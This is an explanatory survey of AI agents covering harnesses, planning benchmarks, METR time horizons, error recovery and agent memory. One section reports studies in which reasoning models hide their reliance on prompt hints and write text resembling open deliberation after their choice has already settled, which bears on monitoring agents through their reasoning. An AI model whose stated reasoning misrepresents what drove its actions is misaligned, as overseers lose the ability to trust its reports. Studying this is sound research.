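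Putting a model in a loop greatly improved its results in early tests. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests that check each proposed repair. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of 2,294 problems when it received files chosen by a keyword search and had to answer in one pass. The same model solved 12.47% when it worked in a loop in the SWE-agent harness.

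On a subset of 300 problems, the single pass solved 2.67%, a loop with an ordinary command line solved 11%, and SWE-agent, a loop with tools designed for a language model, solved 18%. So the loop and the better tools each contributed about half of the gain. The average cost of a solved problem rose from $0.13 with the single pass to $1.67 with SWE-agent.

Adding tools did not always help. When Yang and colleagues gave the model a search tool that showed results one at a time, it tended to go through every result and use up its budget. It solved 12% of the problems, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool.

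A loop isn't always better than a fixed workflow. In results collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o scored 23.2% in SWE-agent, which uses a loop, and 38.8% in Agentless, which uses a fixed workflow.

By 2026, most studies were comparing one loop with another. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 problems. The best and worst harnesses for one model were 19.4 points apart, almost as much as the 22.8 points between the best and worst Claude models in one harness. But OpenHands, an elaborate harness, beat the very simple mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by only 5.5 with a stronger model.

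Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their own experiments on more open-ended tasks, such as generating a whole program, where only the stronger models could make good use of a complex harness. However, they ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so these results are weak evidence about how much a harness adds to a model that already reasons.

A leaderboard usually lists a single run of each combination of model and harness, but two runs of the same agent can give different scores. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore repeated runs with nothing changed and used the differences in score as a baseline. They tested seven models in three harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and the full products Claude Code and OpenCode. They ran four of the models on the larger of their two SWE-bench Verified sets, and the table shows the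 percentage of problems solved. Where there are two numbers, the second is from a repeated run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |

No harness was consistently best. On a separate set of 45 harder problems, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of problems, as did rerunning the same harness. OpenCode was an exception with two models. It did 8 to 9 points worse with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit the output limit, and on the harder problems it did 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four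 times as much for another.

*PolyWorkBench* (2026) found a much bigger difference on long office-style tasks in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of them in Claude Code but only 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex, while the Chinese model GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point across harnesses. Training may be part of the reason, as Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points in another.

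These results suggest that models now do much of what ReAct's prompt had them do, without needing the prompt. A strong model with only a command line now performs nearly as well as the same model in a full product, at least on software repairs. But mini-SWE-agent still uses a loop that runs commands and returns the results. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that agents repaired their mistakes when the harness returned usable feedback, while final checks against criteria the model had made up often missed real errors.

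### Does the written reasoning drive the action?

People who monitor agents would like to read an agent's reasoning to learn why it acted. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written steps to the answer. The steps should be enough to determine the answer and should include everything in the prompt that affected it, and changing them should change the answer. A model can also go straight from the prompt to the answer and produce reasoning that has little connection to that answer.

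The simple training method above doesn't prevent such shortcuts because it checks only the final answer. In one common test, researchers add a hint to the prompt and see whether the model uses it and whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Models without trained reasoning were even less faithful.

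The steps can also be unnecessary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on classifying short texts as positive or negative, and found that only 14.1% of the written steps were necessary to the answer. When asked to explain why each step was needed, the model wrote more steps, but the share that were necessary hardly changed (15.4%). However, the task is easy, and a capable model could probably do it without writing any steps.

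The evidence for faithfulness is stronger on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the task right. The ReAct experiments had already given a small demonstration of this kind. In a household game that the agent was failing, a person edited two of its thoughts, one of which contained an invented fact, and the agent then succeeded.

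Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found evidence both for and against the view that an agent's written reasoning affects its actions, all in a single experiment. The agent, running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose one of four moves. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 near the end, and its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. When the researchers copied reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the copied text. These results suggest that the text affects the action and is not just a justification added afterwards.

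But the choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, while the text still read like open deliberation. Among 753 decisions where the model eventually stated a choice in its reasoning text, the preference had settled earlier in nearly every case, by a median of 523 tokens. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly answered, when they asked, that a wall blocked its way, but still chose to move into it.

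These results come from one fairly small model playing a simple game, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a coding agent. The general pattern probably does, since the 2025 studies of larger models also found reasoning that affected the answer but left things out. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence about an agent's next action, especially on hard tasks, but a harmless-looking explanation is weak evidence that the action is harmless.

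The harness can also log every tool call and result, including any that don't appear in the agent's reasoning. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) compared the thoughts and actions of software agents and found that a single mismatch could cause a failure or raise the cost. It recommends checking explicitly that thoughts and actions agree.

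## Planning: block puzzles and tasks that take people hours

Planning means choosing and ordering actions so that together they reach a goal. It matters because, although an agent can often correct a bad action after seeing its result, some mistakes are hard to undo and a few are permanent. Researchers have tested planning with puzzles in which the model has all the rules and a program can check every step. They have also tested it with software tasks that take skilled people hours and are closer to the work people give agents.

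### A problem with three blocks

A planning problem has a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, a start and a goal. This definition follows *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models. A state s is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out. Its effects are the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). If all of pre(a) holds in s, the action leads to the state

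s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which means: take the old facts, remove those in del(a) and add those in add(a). A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and every fact in the goal holds at the end.

In Blocksworld, the most common test, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. A block has to be clear, with nothing on top of it, before the hand can lift it or place another block on it. Suppose C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

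1. Unstack C from A. The preconditions hold because C is on A, C is clear and the hand is empty. Now the hand holds C, and A is clear.
2. Put C down. All three blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C. C is no longer clear.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B. Both facts in the goal now hold.

The order of the steps matters. Right after step 2, the hand could put A on B and satisfy half of the goal, but it would then have to take A off again before it could lift B onto C. A planner has to consider how each action affects later ones, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. Three blocks on a table have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501 and ten have almost 59 million.

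Programs called classical planners have solved such problems for decades by searching through the states. They need the facts, actions, start and goal described in a formal language, usually PDDL.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and 285 problems about moving packages by truck and plane. Software writes each problem out in English and shows the model one solved example first. It then turns the model's answer back into formal actions, which a validator carries out one by one. Any valid plan counts as correct, so in one published example GPT-4 received credit for a six-step plan where four steps were enough.

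GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 206 of the 600 block problems (34.3%), and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 41. In PlanBench's tests of related skills, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a given plan would work, and why not if it wouldn't, 58.6% of the time. It correctly predicted the state that a sequence of actions would lead to only 31.8% of the time. This may explain much of its trouble with planning, since a plan depends on knowing the state after each step. When it had to make a new plan after an unexpected change, it succeeded 48.1% of the time.

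Valmeekam and colleagues then kept the problems the same but changed the words. "Pick up" became "attack", "stack" became "overcome", and an empty hand became "harmony". Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, but GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%. It fell to 2% when random strings replaced the words. They concluded that GPT-4's original score was more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning. GPT-4 also did no better on problems with short solutions than on those with long ones, although a system that worked through the steps would be expected to do better on the short ones.

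The strange vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4's low score. A person might struggle with "attack" and "harmony" too, but could translate the problem back with a glossary. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4's score rose only to 10% when it was given such a translation.

### A model that proposes and a program that checks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and a co-author of PlanBench, drew a general conclusion from results like these. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), his group argued that language models can neither plan nor reliably check plans by themselves. In this view, models do something close to retrieval: they produce text that resembles plans in their training data. Such text often looks right because the training data contains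 a lot of knowledge about which actions people take to reach which goals. But this general knowledge doesn't ensure that each step in a plan is possible after the one before.

The proposed remedy, LLM-Modulo, uses the model to suggest plans, which it does well, and a separate program to check them against an exact description of the problem. If a plan fails, the program returns the errors it found and the model tries again. The method is sound, meaning that every plan it releases is valid, but it may never find one. Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2024 that it reached 82% on some of the PlanBench block problems and 70% on the package problems.

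The guarantee depends on an accurate description of the problem. In Blocksworld, four short rules describe everything that can happen. But nobody has a complete list of the preconditions and effects of every action on a company's network, so an agent there must rely on partial checks, such as software tests, or try an action and see what happens.

### Reasoning models catch up with the planners

In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the 600 block problems. The best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6%. With the misleading words, o1-preview scored 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%. It scored 37.3% with random strings.

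It was still unreliable. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, it scored 23.6% even with the ordinary words. On 100 problems whose goals no plan could reach, it correctly reported that there was no solution 27% of the time and produced a complete but impossible plan 54% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that recognizing unsolvable problems is useful in computer security, where a defender may want to show that no plan of attack exists against a system.

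The cost also rose, to $42.12 per 100 problems compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), described reasoning models as "significantly better–but still fallible" sources of plans for LLM-Modulo, and found that the checker improved their results too.

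Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, some with up to 477 blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a validator checked every plan. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each system solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in place of every name.

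| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. It solved only 14 fewer problems after renaming. Memory may partly explain this small drop, because the model's written reasoning often identified a familiar puzzle, such as Blocksworld, from the structure alone. But in the four domains it never identified, it lost only seven problems out of 141.

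The claim that language models cannot plan unaided is therefore out of date, at least for problems with complete written rules. The argument for an outside checker has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and the validator separates valid plans from invalid ones. The models' performance is also uneven across domains. In one about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 problems and LAMA solved 34.

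Any valid plan counted as correct in these tests, but finding the shortest plan is harder. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans and use far less energy. Researchers still use block puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tests for shortest plans, and *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) still renames the actions, using labels such as "act3".

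### Time horizons

Real tasks rarely come with complete rules. Someone trying to find out why a program is slow doesn't know at the start which actions will be needed, and each discovery changes the plan. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures performance on such tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure as the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate.

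METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

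P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. If h is two hours and β is 0.7, the curve gives a success rate of 67% on one-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Success reaches 80% only for tasks of about 30 minutes, so a system with a two-hour horizon can still be quite unreliable on one-hour tasks.

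The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many agents could work on them in parallel.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR (2026) calculated in January that horizons had doubled about every seven months over the long run, or a little more than tripled each year. By then, the leading models were starting to become too capable for the test to measure well. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure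 horizons above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next major update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, which probably applies only to the more recent models. At that pace, time horizons grow eightfold each year. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

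### What the horizon leaves out

Many criticisms concern how few tasks support each horizon estimate. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. It also warned that a developer could get a better result by training on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. In March, METR (2026) acknowledged that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

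These problems affect exact values and close comparisons more than the trend. The low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is still more than twice GPT-5's horizon from six months earlier.

A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike most jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, and its first reason for doubt is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR also compares agents with people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows the code would often finish much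 sooner.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code that runs finished models.

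The 46% figure for tasks of a few hours looks low against METR's horizons, since the best models of spring 2026 already had horizons far beyond four hours. Differences between the two measures could account for the gap. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes one of them three hours might take METR's outside testers a day or more. The researchers' work is also messier, and they decide which tasks to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% therefore understates the progress if they gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, but overstates it if they learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

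Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an article on OpenAI's previous report in September, says that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People were still doing much of the recovery from mistakes on tasks of that length.

### Why recovery matters more than accuracy

Longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single error ruins the task, the probability of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 37%, as mentioned earlier.

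Now suppose that the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors. Only the unrepaired ones count, so the probability becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With p at 99% and r at 90%, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time. The table shows the success rates for shorter and longer tasks.

| Errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
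|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 9 in 10 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without repairs and 693 with them. A model that made a tenth as many errors at each step would achieve the same gain without repairs, but it may be much easier to provide a good test suite that shows the agent its errors.

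The calculation assumes that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another, and that every mistake is equally likely to be repaired. Neither assumption is quite true of real agents.

The formula is too pessimistic when errors cluster. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of 100 and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. Its average accuracy per step and its success rate on whole tasks are both 99%, however long the tasks are. Errors may also cluster in long block puzzles. GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps, in a domain about elevators. If errors were independent, a model would need about 99.96% accuracy at each step to have a 50% chance of producing a valid plan that long, but a model that has found the right routine can repeat it many times.

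Clustering also makes some failures much harder to fix. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Retrying can help with the mixed third, but it would mostly have produced more failures on the tasks where GPT-5 always failed.

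In other cases the formula is too optimistic. An early mistake can stay in the context or in the agent's notes and lead to more mistakes, as in the ReAct runs that kept repeating the same useless actions. Some errors go unnoticed because the agent's own check is wrong. Some actions can't be undone. An intruder can't take back an alarm once it goes off, and a defender who mistakenly disconnects a hospital's server interrupts the hospital's work before noticing the mistake.

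### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) directly measures consistency on tasks that should be easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

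The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which scores whole groups of answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, with 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on whole groups. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% on single answers but only 63% on whole groups. A few of its failures were refusals to answer.

Those drops are large, but independent errors would have produced much larger ones. With 16 independent answers, an accuracy of 97.8% on each would give a whole-group score of 70%, and 91.2% would give 23%. Both models did far better because their failures were concentrated on certain questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on whole groups came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time.

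However, a model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail another. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row. If its errors on different versions were independent, it would do this for all four versions in a group 77.4% of the time. It actually did so 80.5% of the time.

The failure rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues included only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, a problem that matters little to an agent that works with text and code. People also made mistakes, with individual testers getting 90.8% of the original questions right. The test didn't involve agents, which can use tools to check an answer.

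Still, the pattern suggests that an agent might recover from some of its mistakes by stating the problem differently, since most groups with any failure had only one troublesome version. When a model always gets a question wrong, this is more promising than running the same request again, which helps only with questions it sometimes gets right.

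## Adapting over time: Reflexion, Voyager and agents that keep notes

An agent that restarts a failed task from scratch has no record of what went wrong, so it may well make the same mistake again. Adaptation is a change in later behaviour caused by the results of earlier actions, and it requires the agent to carry something over from the earlier attempt. The agent can keep this information in its context, in files that the harness stores, or in the model's parameters.

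### Context, files and parameters

*AI Meets Brain* (2025) similarly divides the memory of language models into working memory (the context), external memory and parametric memory. The three types differ most in how long a change lasts.

| Where the change sits | How it gets there | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The harness appends each result | Until the session ends or a summary leaves it out | A coding agent reads an error and edits the file differently |
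| Notes, skills and other files | The agent or harness writes a file and loads it later | Until someone changes or deletes the file | A note on how to run a project's tests |
| Parameters | Training adjusts the numbers | Until more training changes them | A model trained on successful runs |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents build on earlier work, puts the lasting changes into one formula:

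(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for what the agent stores outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. Training changes θ, but most of today's agents keep θ fixed and change only s.

Agents with bigger context windows still need files. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even a 200,000-token window keeps nothing from one session to the next. The window also offers no way to pick out the relevant parts of several months of history, or to control who can see or delete them.

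### Reflexion: a written lesson after each failure

A ReAct agent could correct itself during a run, but it started the next run with the same prompt as before. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added a written lesson between runs:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. Depending on the task, this is a check against the right answer, a simple rule, a set of software tests or another call to a language model.
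3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record of it and writes a short explanation of what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The harness saves the explanation. It usually keeps only the last one to three.
5. The agent tries the same task again, with the saved explanations in its context.

In one published run, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp in the household game ALFWorld. It found a mug on desk 1, next to a lamp, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there, so the run failed. In its written lesson, the agent attributed the failure to the order of its search, advised finding the lamp before the mug, and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp. The diagnosis was doubtful, since the successful run also picked up the mug first, but knowing the lamp's correct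 location was enough for the agent to complete the task.

Shinn and colleagues ran 134 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-3. A rule stopped an attempt if the agent kept getting the same response to the same action, or took more than 30 actions. Within 12 trials, the agent completed 130 of the tasks, 22 percentage points more than ReAct alone. The ReAct-only agent could also restart, but it stopped improving after six or seven trials. However, each retry took place in the same room, so some of the lessons were probably just where objects were, which would not help in a different house.

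On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score with ReAct from 39% to 51%. After each attempt, the test harness told the agent whether its answer matched the correct one, which most users couldn't do. Retries alone don't explain the gain, since agents that retried without written lessons solved none of the questions they had failed at first. In a version where the model received the relevant passages, seeing its previous attempt with a written lesson raised the score 8 points more than seeing the attempt alone.

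### When the signal of failure is wrong

For programming problems, the agent wrote up to six tests and used them to judge its programs. The table shows GPT-4's scores and how often its tests were wrong, both as percentages.

| Problem set | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed its tests | Correct programs among those that failed its tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1 | 40 |
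| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13 | 37 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16 | 59 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16 | 51 |

Reflexion made GPT-4 slightly worse on MBPP in Python. Shinn and colleagues blame wrong programs that passed the agent's tests, because the agent stops as soon as its tests pass. That can't be the whole explanation, since the rate of such errors was the same in Rust, where the score went up. False alarms may also have mattered. In Python, most of the programs that failed the agent's tests were actually correct, and each of these failures prompted the agent to revise working code.

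Reflexion also reports results with parts of the method removed, using 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With written lessons but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was finished and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no written lessons, it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each gap is only four problems, so the sizes are rough, but the pattern makes sense because the tests detect a failure and the lesson helps the agent act on it.

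Reflexion did not help the weak open model starchat-beta, which scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it. The method also helped little in WebShop, a simulated shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't useful. They suggest that shopping there needs more varied searches than the agent came up with.

### Voyager: a library of programs that worked

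Reflexion keeps explanations of failures. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, kept successful programs instead, and used them on new tasks. Their agent played Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. It ran on GPT-4, received descriptions of the game as text and acted by writing code:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings, possessions and record so far. The overall aim is to discover as many different things as possible.
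2. The harness retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library. It does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. GPT-4 writes a program, which can call the retrieved ones. The harness runs it and returns the game's messages and any errors.
4. A separate GPT-4 call looks at the state of the game and judges whether the task is done. If not, it suggests what to change.
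5. If the task is done, the harness saves the program with a description. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

The feedback in step 3 can be very specific. One message showed that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks. In another case, GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and the error led it to make a wooden axe instead.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. The journal version of *Voyager* (Wang et al., 2024) gives 3.1 times. Voyager was also the only agent to make a diamond tool, but in only one of three runs. No existing language-model agent worked in Minecraft without changes, so Wang and colleagues adapted the competing agents themselves. A specialist in those systems might have got better results from them.

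Removing or replacing parts of Voyager shows what each one added. When its tasks were chosen at random, Voyager found 93% fewer items, because many tasks are impossible before the agent has the right tools. Without the check in step 4, it found 73% fewer. Without the library, it did well early on but tended to level off later. It found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5.

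The best evidence that the library carried over comes from a test in a new world, where the agent started with no items and had to do four tasks it had never done. The table gives the average number of rounds for successful attempts, with the number of successes out of three in brackets.

| System | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) |
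| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | – (0) | 30 (2) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |

The library cut the number of rounds by 22% to 47%. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it, so the library mainly made the agent faster. Most of Voyager's advantage over AutoGPT in this test must come from something else, probably the check in step 4, which AutoGPT lacked. That check once failed to count a piece of spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

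### Notes, skills and "dreaming" in 2026

Current products use descendants of both methods, along with ways to keep a long session within the context window. Anthropic offers developers saved notes, compaction (summarising a long history) and tool-result clearing, which deletes old results that the agent could fetch again but keeps a record of the call.

Skills are the closest match to Voyager's library. According to Schneider, a skill is a set of instructions and resources, such as code, for a particular kind of task, and the agent loads it when that task comes up. Agents can write and update skills themselves.

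Some personal assistants go further and revise the instructions that define them. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people can run on their own machines. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that a file called SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality, values and communication style, and that the agent reads it at the start of every session. Another file, MEMORY.md, holds what the agent chooses to retain. According to OpenClaw's documentation, there are also daily notes, which the agent can search but doesn't load on every turn. A background process called dreaming condenses useful material from these notes into MEMORY.md. Before compaction, OpenClaw also reminds the agent to save anything important, without showing this step to the user.

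Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports that a user found seven such files, all of which the system updated on its own. The one about the user contained a "Strategic decision filter" that the user recognised as accurate but had never dictated. This is a single anecdote, and people tend to judge descriptions of themselves generously, but it shows that these files can come to contain conclusions as well as facts the user has supplied.

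*Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes between gathering knowledge and improving the procedure that gathers it. Saving a note about a user's preferred meeting times is gathering knowledge. An assistant that rewrote its instructions about what to put in its notes would change U in the formula as well as s. The paper also describes current products such as Codex as mostly following fixed memory routines, with some freedom to choose what to save.

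### Do agents improve with experience?

An agent can have a good memory and still not get better at its work. *MemoryBench* (2025) notes that most earlier tests of memory gave a system conversations or user profiles and then asked questions about them. Such tests measure recall, but to measure improvement, researchers need a series of related tasks and a comparison with the same agent starting fresh each time.

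*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in six areas, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that works out the naming scheme early should need fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

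Their main measure, normalised gain, is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40% when it starts fresh and 55% with experience, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best system's gain was about the same. The table shows the gain, in percent, for three of the models with different kinds of memory. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, while ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each problem.

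| Model | Full history in context | Notepad written by the model | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | Claude Code 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | Mem0 20.2, Codex 14.6, ACE 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems, but their results only partly support this. The full history beat the notepad with two of the models, and it beat ACE, which also cost the most. But Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini did slightly better with the notepad, though the difference was within the margin of error. Each series also had only tens of problems, so keeping everything was feasible, which it isn't for someone who has used an assistant every day for a year.

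The notepad's one advantage was that, with Sonnet, it was the best at carrying knowledge across a change in the task, though the full history and Claude Code were better at picking up new information afterwards. On a set of medical studies, no system gained much, although experts had judged the pattern learnable. The agents seem to have followed misleading correlations instead.

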